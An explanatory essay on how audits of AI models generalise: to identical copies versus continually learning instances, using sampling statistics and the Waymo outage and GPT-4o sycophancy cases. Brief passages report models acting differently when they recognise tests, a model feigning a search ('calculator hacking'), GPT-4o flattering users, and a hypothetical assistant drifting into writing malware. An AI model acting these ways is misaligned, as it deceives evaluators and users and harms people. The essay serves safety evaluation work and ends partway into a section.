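# Auditing identical copies of an AI model and auditing instances that keep learning

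## What an audit vouches for when a model is copied and when it keeps learning

A modern AI model is a very large calculation. Its architecture fixes the order of the steps, and its weights, the numbers set by training, determine how it turns input into output. An audit is an examination of the model against stated criteria that ends in a recorded finding. Certification is a formal decision, based on audit evidence, that the model meets a standard or rule. Auditors usually examine a model at one moment, but customers and regulators then rely on the finding for months, wherever the model runs. How far they can rely on it depends on what happens to the model after the audit.

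Suppose a company deploys a coding assistant in a million instances. An instance is one running deployment of the model together with whatever state it has built up, such as the assistant in one programmer's editor. Auditors test whether the assistant refuses to write malware and follows ordinary secure-coding guidelines, and it passes. If every instance is a copy, with the same weights and settings and no state of its own, the audit of one instance covers all of them, because they don't differ in any way a test could detect. If each instance is a learner, its later behaviour depends on what it has encountered since release. One might be used at a security firm, mostly to work on exploits, and another at a bank whose programmers reject slow code. The audit's finding is still true of the assistant as it was on release day, but six months later it may not be true of any instance.

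### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The coding assistant example comes, with some changes, from *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The essay describes four steps in the usual life of a language model. The developer trains the model, freezes the weights, evaluates the result and deploys it. The value of the evaluation depends on freezing the weights. When a government institute tests a model M for dangerous capabilities, its report is useful because the public then gets M as well. Conversations with users don't change the weights. To improve the model, the company gathers feedback for some months, trains a second version, tests it and swaps it in.

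This sequence supports two assumptions, which Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call user invariance and temporal invariance. User invariance means that the same input gives the same probability distribution of outputs for every user, and temporal invariance means that it gives the same distribution on every day. Two copies will often answer the same question in different words, because these models choose their output partly at random, but the probability of each answer is the same for both. If the assistant writes an exploitable bug in 2 of every 100 answers to a certain request, it does so at that rate for the bank, the security firm and everyone else.

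Neither assumption holds automatically. A provider can change a model without announcing it, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes that outsiders have little visibility into how often this happens, so an audit also has to confirm that the running copies are the same as the tested ones. Even when both assumptions hold, testing is incomplete, because auditors try some thousands of inputs and programmers will type millions of others. An auditor of copies still has to infer how the model will behave on untested inputs, but doesn't also have to infer whether other instances will behave like the tested one or whether its behavior will change after the test.

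### The state of an instance

Pacchiardi and colleagues have a compact way of writing this down. A system draws its output from

*p*(· | *z*, *x*)

where *x* is the input and *z* is the internal state of the instance, meaning everything it carries from the past that can affect the answer: earlier messages, stored memories, the weights themselves. The dot stands for the whole range of possible outputs. After each exchange an update rule turns the old state into a new one, using the input, the output and whatever feedback came back, such as a programmer keeping or deleting the suggested code. In a frozen system the state never moves from its value at release, *z*₀, and the distribution depends on *x* alone.

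An auditor who tests before release samples from *p*(· | *z*₀, *x*) for a chosen list of inputs. A programmer who uses the assistant in June gets *p*(· | *z*, *x*), with whatever *z* that instance has reached by then. These distributions are the same for a copy, but if the instance keeps learning, how they differ depends on the update rule and the instance's experience, neither of which the auditor examines by testing *z*₀.

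An instance also influences the experience it learns from. An assistant that is good at a certain kind of task will get more tasks of that kind, and an agent that chooses its own tools also chooses part of what it sees next. So an instance's behaviour can diverge further from that of the others the longer it runs. This is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test trajectories, the paths that instances' behaviour takes as experience accumulates, as well as the released model.

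They sort systems by where the change happens.

| Level | What can change after release | How long the change lasts | In the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing; each query stands alone | No change to last | It answers each request with no view of the previous one |
| In-context | The context window, the text the model has in front of it | Until the session ends | It picks up a naming style from earlier in the conversation |
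| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | It keeps a note of how the team runs its tests |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions | Its weights shift as programmers accept or reject suggestions |

A real product can combine several of these.

"Frozen" has a very strict meaning in this scheme. A chatbot that can refer back to the user's previous message is already an in-context learner, so hardly any product on sale would qualify as frozen. For audits, it is more convenient to use *frozen model* for a model whose weights do not change after release, even if its context or memory does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the word in nearly the same sense.

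On that looser usage, an instance can adapt within a conversation and still be a copy. If the whole conversation so far counts as part of *x*, invariance holds again, because any copy that receives the same conversation has the same odds for its next reply. Nothing carries over when the session ends. In principle, the same approach works for memory, the text or data that an instance stores and reads again in later sessions, but the auditor would need the contents of that particular store, which don't exist yet on release day. If the weights have changed, the auditor needs the new weights themselves, because the change isn't stored as text that could be pasted into a fresh copy. To repair a memory store, an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative holds that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

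Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude new versions from the provider and fine-tuning (further training of a released model on new data) that a user starts deliberately. They study continual learning, by which they mean automatic, ongoing adaptation to experience after release, so a one-off training job doesn't fit. That boundary seems fair for them but would be a bad one for an auditor, because a fine-tuned assistant no longer has the weights that passed the audit, and whether someone changed them deliberately makes no difference to the finding.

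### One central learner or a million separate ones

Storage-based and parameter-based learning can each run separately for each user or centrally, with everyone's experience feeding one shared store or set of weights. For an auditor, this difference matters about as much as whether the learning is storage-based or parameter-based.

With a central learner, *z* is the same for all users at any given moment but changes from week to week, so user invariance holds and temporal invariance does not. An auditor's findings about today's version apply to every user until the next update. With separate learners, neither invariance holds. The million instances of the coding assistant start from the same *z*₀ but soon reach a million different states, and testing one instance gives direct evidence only about that instance.

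The best-documented central learner in commercial use is Composer, the coding assistant in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrains the model on its users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, and can release the result as often as every five hours. At that pace it would release about 1,750 models a year, and an annual audit would cover one of them. An audit's findings therefore expire quickly, but the company can renew them by running each candidate through its own test suites before release, which is feasible because there is only one candidate at a time.

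Even here, "uniform across users" is not quite true, because the company measured its improvements with A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. During a test, two versions are in service, which is still few enough for an auditor to handle.

When instances keep learning separately, Pacchiardi and colleagues say the ideal would be to test every instance after every update, but they judge this infeasible once the adaptation is frequent and specific to each user. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) writes that regulators would then face at least as many models as users. An audit before release could establish how much a model helps with building a bioweapon, but it would miss what the model later learned in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory that had no bad intentions.

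The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar hypothetical scenario for the coding assistant. When the assistant refuses a request, programmers sometimes object that they are security professionals who need the code for a penetration test, and often this is true. If the update rule rewards satisfied users, the assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and it gives way a little sooner each time. The audited refusal rate is then wrong, even though nobody has attacked the assistant. In a central learner, this change would happen once and affect every user, so a single test could reveal it. In separate learners, the change would vary, perhaps being severe in a few hundred instances and slight in the rest, and a modest sample could easily miss those few hundred.

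### What companies have deployed by late 2026

In-context adaptation is everywhere, and storage-based learning is now common too. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page from the second half of 2026, memory is on by default for Claude's individual users, on free and paid plans, and off by default for organisations. Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation, and each project has its own memory space. A person with three projects therefore has at least four separate states, one for each project and one for everything else. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that the system continually updates from past chats and, depending on plan and region, from files and connected apps such as Gmail. An instance with access to a user's email takes in material that the user never typed and that other people may have written.

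OpenAI may also use chats from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user switches this off. This is the older, slower kind of central learning, in which the experience goes into a model for everyone and the developer can evaluate that model before release.

Companies also sell fine-tuning, though less uniformly than before. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used with the base model, and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Each job produces a separate tuned model. Unless the customer opts out, the job also exports intermediate checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), and in Google's sample output each checkpoint has its own address for receiving requests. One job can therefore produce several slightly different usable models, and an auditor would need to ask which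 one the customer is running.

OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so the number of these altered models will fall gradually.

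Frequent retraining of one shared model remains unusual. Composer had a predecessor in Tab, the Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which was handling over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version and collecting data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most other providers released a new model every few months. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 30, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that Cursor is now called Grok Build and keeps the software that made it popular. Both accounts of the retraining are older than that report, so they are good evidence of practice up to March 2026 but weaker evidence of practice in December.

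No leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights for each user. Wilf-Townsend said in December 2025 that none had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use, and in January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. In February the market-research company S&P Global (2026) noted that most deployed generative systems do not update their weights during use, despite a common belief that they learn on the job. These statements are nine months to a year old, a long time in this field, but newer help pages from Anthropic and OpenAI are consistent with them. The pages describe personalisation through notes, summaries and retrieved documents, and do not mention changing weights for individual users.

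Some of the obstacles are technical, and *When Memories Get Good*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, names two. Updating the weights of a single instance tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities, and one instance gathers so little usable data that only very small updates are possible. Its author is fairly confident that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) treats current methods more as stopgaps, and says that small adapters on a frozen base model work for small updates.

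If the essay is right, the separate learners that auditors examine over the next few years will mostly have fixed weights and growing memories. But in March 2026 Jackson and colleagues wrote that they were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, each trained on that organisation's own use. That would be far from one model per programmer, but customers of the same product would no longer run the same weights.

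## How far tests of one instance speak for the others

Suppose the coding assistant passes all 3,000 tests in an audit. If its million instances are identical copies, the result applies to all of them. If the instances keep learning, the strength of the evidence depends on how the auditor spread the tests across them. Running 100 tests on each of 30 instances can provide as little evidence as 144 independent tests.

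### What a clean result proves about copies

Suppose a copy fails on a fraction *p* of requests and an auditor draws *n* requests at random from real use. The copy passes any one of them with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, it passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants to rule out failure rates that would make a clean run surprising, and by convention "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less. So the largest rate that the auditor can't rule out is the solution of

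(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise it to about 0.16%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates an exact bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, for 520 harmful prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench.

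The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the auditor has not ruled out 0.1%. A million copies that each answer ten requests a day handle 10 million requests, so at that rate they would fail about 10,000 times a day on average. The failures could arrive together if many copies meet the same input. To lower the upper bound to ten failures a day, the auditor would need 3 million tests with no failures. The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies volume by failure rate, using three definitions of failure. The strictest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts gibberish.

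Because it makes no difference which copy receives a test, auditors can pool results from the developer, a government institute and a customer, provided all three ran the same weights with the same settings. They can also include records from real use. If the assistant handled one day's 10 million requests correctly, the bound on its failure rate would fall to 3 in 10 million, which is lower than laboratory tests could establish.

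An absence of complaints is weaker evidence than an absence of failures, because a programmer who doesn't notice an exploitable bug won't report it. If users and monitoring catch one failure in a hundred, 10 million requests with no detected failures provide about as much evidence as 100,000 tests with no failures.

### Tests that resemble real use

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kaur gives an extreme case, in which a model fails only on a kind of request that is very rare in the tests and very common in practice. Such a model could still get a clean result, so a clean result puts no limit on failures after release without some argument connecting the tests to real use.

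OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to connect tests to deployment directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Using real conversations also helps because models can often tell when they are being tested. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of ordinary conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean run of recognisable tests is much weaker evidence than 3/*n* implies.

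The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live product. An auditor who relies on replayed conversations should probably allow for the bound being off by a factor of several or more.

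Sometimes auditors want an unrepresentative sample, for example one with many more requests for malware than the assistant normally gets. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* how to correct for this by weighting each failure by how common the input is in real use divided by how common it is in the tests. The auditor has to know this ratio, and it has to have an upper limit.

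Li and colleagues mainly study a different quantity, the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. They sorted the failures in a dataset of real coding sessions into 538 categories. Their method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough, and the bound remains valid. So 3,000 tests can give a tight bound on one well-defined failure while leaving many other kinds undiscovered.

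Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 samples of production traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, with a detection threshold of 20 in 700,000 (0.00286%). The zero-failure bound would have been 3 in 700,000. Their threshold is higher because they trusted their search to notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. They concede that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Among the million copies of the coding assistant, a failure that occurs once in 10 million requests would happen about once a day.

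### When the required failure rate is very low

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one system would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. Running 10,000 systems in parallel would cut the wait to 114 years.

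With a million copies, the same arithmetic gives about 14 months. AI models are easier to assess than aircraft in this respect, because a popular model builds up experience much faster. But that experience comes after release, so users bear the risk while the evidence is being gathered.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which the assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. Suppose a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the assessor began with no opinion about its failure rate. The probability that it survives for a further time *t* is

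*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. Likewise, after the coding assistant passes 3,000 tests without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 3,000 requests will all go well. A million copies together handle 3,000 requests in about 26 seconds.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims very high reliability after a feasible amount of testing must already have believed in it strongly, and that this belief needs its own scientific support. Practitioners have partly accepted the point. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

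Later Bayesian work tries to make the prior belief explicit and to ask for as little of it as possible. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, helped to start this approach, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. For example, suppose an auditor is 80% confident, before any testing, that the assistant fails at most once in 100,000 requests, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the assistant has an 80% chance of failing at exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 20% chance of failing at just over 1 in 1,000. After *n* clean tests, the auditor's confidence is at least

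0.8 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 1,570 tests, roughly half of the usual 3,000. An auditor who started at 50% would need about 2,970. The reduction therefore comes from the initial 80%, and it isn't obvious what could justify that figure for a language model, whose developers can't derive a failure rate from its training. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend the approach to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. They include that doubt in the calculation and still obtain a conservative bound from failure-free tests.

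Auditors can also extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces a bad output, even if that probability is tiny. It then fits a curve to the ten most dangerous queries and uses it to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. When a test produces no bad outputs, this method gives much more information than the count of zero. But the forecasts carry no guarantee, and those for the single worst query were too low 34% of the time.

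### Sampling learners in two stages

With learners, the auditor needs a random sample of instances and then a set of tests within each one. Statisticians call this two-stage sampling. Call the number of instances *K* and the number of tests in each *m*. The total is *Km*, but tests of the same instance tend to agree with one another, because they all reflect whatever that instance has learned. An approximate correction from survey statistics gives the effective sample size:

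*Km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the intraclass correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups (in this case, instances). If *r* is 0, the instances are as alike as copies, and every test counts as an independent test. If *r* is 1, each instance either always passes or always fails, so an auditor needs only one test to find out which.

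With 30 instances, 100 tests in each and *r* = 0.2, the effective sample size is 3,000/20.8, or about 144. The zero-failure bound rises from 0.1% to about 2%. The same 3,000 tests are worth much more when the auditor spreads them out:

| Instances (*K*) | Tests in each (*m*) | Effective sample size at *r* = 0.2 | Approximate bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 144 | 2% |
| 300 | 10 | 1,071 | 0.3% |
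| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Adding tests to the same 30 instances barely helps. However large *m* becomes, the effective sample size can't exceed *K*/*r*, which is 150 here.

Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers counted as only 407 independent ones. That study grouped answers by prompt, though, and an auditor of instances that keep learning would have to measure *r* with instances as the groups. Thirty groups may also be too few for the usual methods of computing error bars, which tend to make the bars too narrow when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, cites a customary minimum of about 50 groups.

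The correction is only rough when failures are rare. It describes how much an average varies from sample to sample, but the zero-failure bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which can differ a lot between populations with the same *r*. Suppose about a tenth of the instances fail on roughly a fifth of requests and the rest never fail. Then *r* is about 0.2, and a clean run on 30 instances gives a bound of 2%, as the formula predicts. If the failure rates instead vary smoothly, following the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for grouped tests, *r* can still be 0.2 but the bound is about 0.7%. The auditor can't tell from a clean run which description is right, and can't estimate *r* from it either, because the results don't vary when every test passes. The estimate has to come from something else, such as a more common failure or a graded score on the same instances.

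### A few bad instances among many

The average failure rate can also be low while a small number of instances behave badly. Suppose 0.1% of the coding assistants have learned to give way when a programmer objects to a refusal, and now write malware on 5% of the relevant requests, while the others never do. The average failure rate is 1 in 20,000. But a population of a million would contain a thousand bad instances, which the same thousand users can exploit repeatedly.

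Let *q* be the share of bad instances and *d* the probability that *m* tests expose a bad one. A randomly chosen instance shows a failure with probability *qd*, so to be 95% sure of catching at least one, the auditor needs

(1 − *qd*)ᴷ ≤ 0.05

With one test per instance, *d* is 5% and the auditor needs about 60,000 instances. With 59 tests, *d* is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, and about 3,150 instances are enough.

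| Tests per instance | Chance of exposing a bad instance | Instances needed | Total tests | Total cost if opening an instance costs as much as 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59,900 | 59,900 | 659,000 |
| 17 | 58% | 5,150 | 87,500 | 139,000 |
| 59 | 95% | 3,150 | 186,000 | 217,000 |

Testing each instance once takes the fewest tests, and the zero-failure bound then applies to the average failure rate of 1 in 20,000. But a pass is almost no evidence that an instance is good, since a bad one would pass 95% of the time. With 59 tests per instance, the auditor can identify which of the sampled instances are bad and has a good chance of learning what they have in common.

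Getting access to a learner also takes work, because the auditor may need the customer's permission and a snapshot of the instance's memory or weights. Once access to an instance takes more work than about two tests, the 59-test design takes less work overall than the one-test design. If access takes as much work as ten tests, the best choice is between the two designs, at about 17 tests per instance.

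Hidden differences between instances also distort estimates of the risk from repeated requests. Suppose 1% of instances comply with every harmful request, the others refuse every one, and a particular misuse takes two successful requests. An auditor who treats the requests as independent would put the risk at 1 in 10,000. The actual risk is 1 in 100, because an instance that complies with the first request will also comply with the second. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind to show that a limit on the average success rate doesn't limit the risk from a sequence of requests.

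They also show how much depends on whether an agent keeps its progress. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the risk of it completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each step it has completed, they support that claim for only ten attempts. An instance that saves partial results in its memory is closer to the second case.

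Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling to deal with a few bad items among many. An inspector draws some items from a lot and accepts the whole lot if the number of defective ones doesn't exceed a limit. The inspector can make two errors, accepting a bad lot or rejecting a good one, and Butler and Finelli use the same two errors for software tests. An inspector who tests 59 items and allows no defects will accept a lot with 5% defective items only about 5% of the time, but will also reject about a quarter of the lots in which only 0.5% are defective. An inspector who tests 93 items and allows one defect has the same protection against the bad lot and rejects only 8% of the better lots. An auditor of learners could likewise allow a small number of minor failures, as long as the auditor sets that number before testing starts.

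Identical copies don't need to be sampled this way, because a batch of identical items is either all good or all bad. Instances that keep learning are more like a batch of bolts, but the comparison is imperfect. One measurement can show that a bolt is too wide, while it may take dozens of tests to identify a bad instance. An instance also keeps changing after it is inspected, unlike a bolt. Inspectors don't normally mix bolts from different machines in one batch. Similarly, if instances at security firms learn different things than instances at banks do, the auditor should sample the two groups separately, and each group needs a full-sized sample to get the same bound.

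### Errors to look for in an audit report

A reader who has only the report can still check for several mistakes:

- The report counts repeated tests of one learner as independent. Ecologists call this pseudoreplication, and *GYROval* applies the term to language models. The report should state *K* and *m* separately, along with the value of *r* and where it came from.
- The numerator and denominator count different things. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four flagged cases among 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so the card doesn't reveal how often a single response was harmful, which is what a user would want to know.
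- The report treats a hundred attempts by one expert as a hundred tests. If the expert chose each attempt in the light of the last, Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial.
- The operator chose the instances, or only volunteers took part. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) points out that a sample can't show whether the population contains groups that the sample missed. The reader needs to know how the auditor drew it and from what list.
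- The tests cover only part of the product's use. The ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues left out enterprise customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, and said so. A report that doesn't mention exclusions may still have them.
- The developer fixed a failure during the audit, and the report adds the tests from before the fix to the clean run after it. A fix can introduce new faults, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, so the count for the zero-failure bound should start again from zero.
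- An AI judge graded the answers, and nobody measured how many failures it missed. If it catches 80% of them, a bound of 0.1% is really 0.125%.
- The report says that the auditors "observed no failures" and gives no bound. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate.

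## Testing for failures that all copies share

If the coding assistant writes an exploitable bug whenever a programmer asks for a certain kind of login page, all million copies have that weakness, because they run the same weights. How many fail on the same day depends on how many programmers ask for that page. So an auditor of copies has to look for the weakness and for events that could trigger it in many copies at once.

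### Shared weaknesses and shared triggers

If each of a million instances fails with probability 0.001 on any given day, the average is 1,000 failures a day, but the spread around that average depends heavily on how the failures are related. If the instances fail independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, and almost every day brings between 900 and 1,100 failures. If they all fail together, the standard deviation is about 31,600, because on average no instances fail on 999 days out of 1,000 and all million fail on the remaining day.

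Real systems fall somewhere in between. Let *N* be the number of instances, *p* the failure probability and *c* the correlation between the failures of any two instances on the same day. The variance of the daily total is

*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

| Correlation *c* | Mean failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 318 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
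| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 31,607 |

A correlation of 0.001 between failures is too small to notice by comparing two instances, but across a million instances it makes the standard deviation of the number of failures about 32 times larger than if the failures were independent. This matters most when people have to deal with failures as they happen. A company's reviewers might be able to handle 1,000 bugs every day but not a million on one day.

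Identical weights don't create this correlation by themselves. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that a copy fails on input *x*. If each copy gets its own randomly drawn input, the copies fail independently. If they all get the same input on a given day, the correlation is

*c* = Var(*f*(*X*)) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *X* is that day's input. Imagine an input that arrives on one day in 500 and makes a copy fail half the time, while no other input causes any failures. The overall failure rate is still 0.001, but *c* is about 0.5, and about 500,000 copies fail on the day the input arrives. The rest escape only because the model chooses its output partly at random.

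For the coding assistant, a shared trigger might be a new release of a popular library, or a trick spreading on social media for getting around refusals. It might also be an outage at a service that every copy relies on, which is roughly what happened to a fleet of driverless taxis.

### The Waymo blackout and the GPT-4o update

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three robotaxis obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

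Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Occasionally, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that a move is safe. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes Waymo's explanation that the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests" and then a backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights.

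A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably have gone well, because an employee would have been free to answer. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car asks for help once an hour at random times and each request takes a minute, about 17 employees are busy on average. If all 1,000 cars ask at once, those 17 employees need about an hour to answer them. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the real fleet because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars.

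The robotaxis also blocked one another, according to the Stanford commentary, which warns against treating each vehicle as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks too, and says an earthquake or flood could leave hundreds of cars stalled.

OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o in April 2025 arose without an outside trigger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to the model on a Thursday and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

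The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. People tend to like flattery, so their approval was partly a result of the fault. The company's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

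### Whether a mixture of models would do better

An obvious remedy is to use several different models, so that no single flaw reaches everyone. When everyone relies on the same algorithm instead, economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without the unusual shock that the analogy suggests is necessary.

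In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list. A firm can make its list with a human evaluator or an algorithm. The human evaluators make independent errors, whereas the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Welfare is the combined true quality of the two people hired.

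The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when the competitor choosing before it is less accurate, because better candidates are left over. Under these conditions, for any level of accuracy among human evaluators, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither used it.

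The proof varies the algorithm's accuracy. A firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers an independent list when the algorithm is only as accurate as the humans, and prefers the algorithm when it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent between the two, but it would gain if its competitor switched to a human evaluator, since the competitor would then leave better candidates behind. So two firms with human evaluators do better than two firms with the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, and then both firms strictly prefer to use it.

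An auditor who finds that a model beats the alternatives for one user can't conclude that everyone should use it. But this result depends on firms competing for the same people, so it doesn't apply to two programmers who ask for different functions, because neither takes anything from the other.

Raghavan later reconsidered the case against monoculture with Brian Hedden. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they conclude that several common objections fail. The best-known objection is that anyone the shared algorithm ranks low will be shut out everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. With three candidates and two firms, a given candidate ends up jobless under 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one third in both cases.

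In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. The simulation counted interviews rather than hires, however, and Hedden and Raghavan argue that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

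I find their reply convincing for hiring, but it doesn't carry over to most safety failures.

 

If every copy of a medical chatbot gives the same wrong dose, there is no fixed limit on how many patients it can harm, and no other patient gains from the error. Hiring differs because the number of jobs is fixed, so when a model wrongly rejects one applicant, another can get the job.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that several independent algorithms together contain more information than one. They propose combining the algorithms into an ensemble, a single system that averages their scores and that everyone uses. In theory, the ensemble does at least as well as the separate algorithms, but they leave open whether anyone could build it in practice. Its value also depends on how often the combined algorithms make the same mistakes.

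### How often different models make the same mistakes

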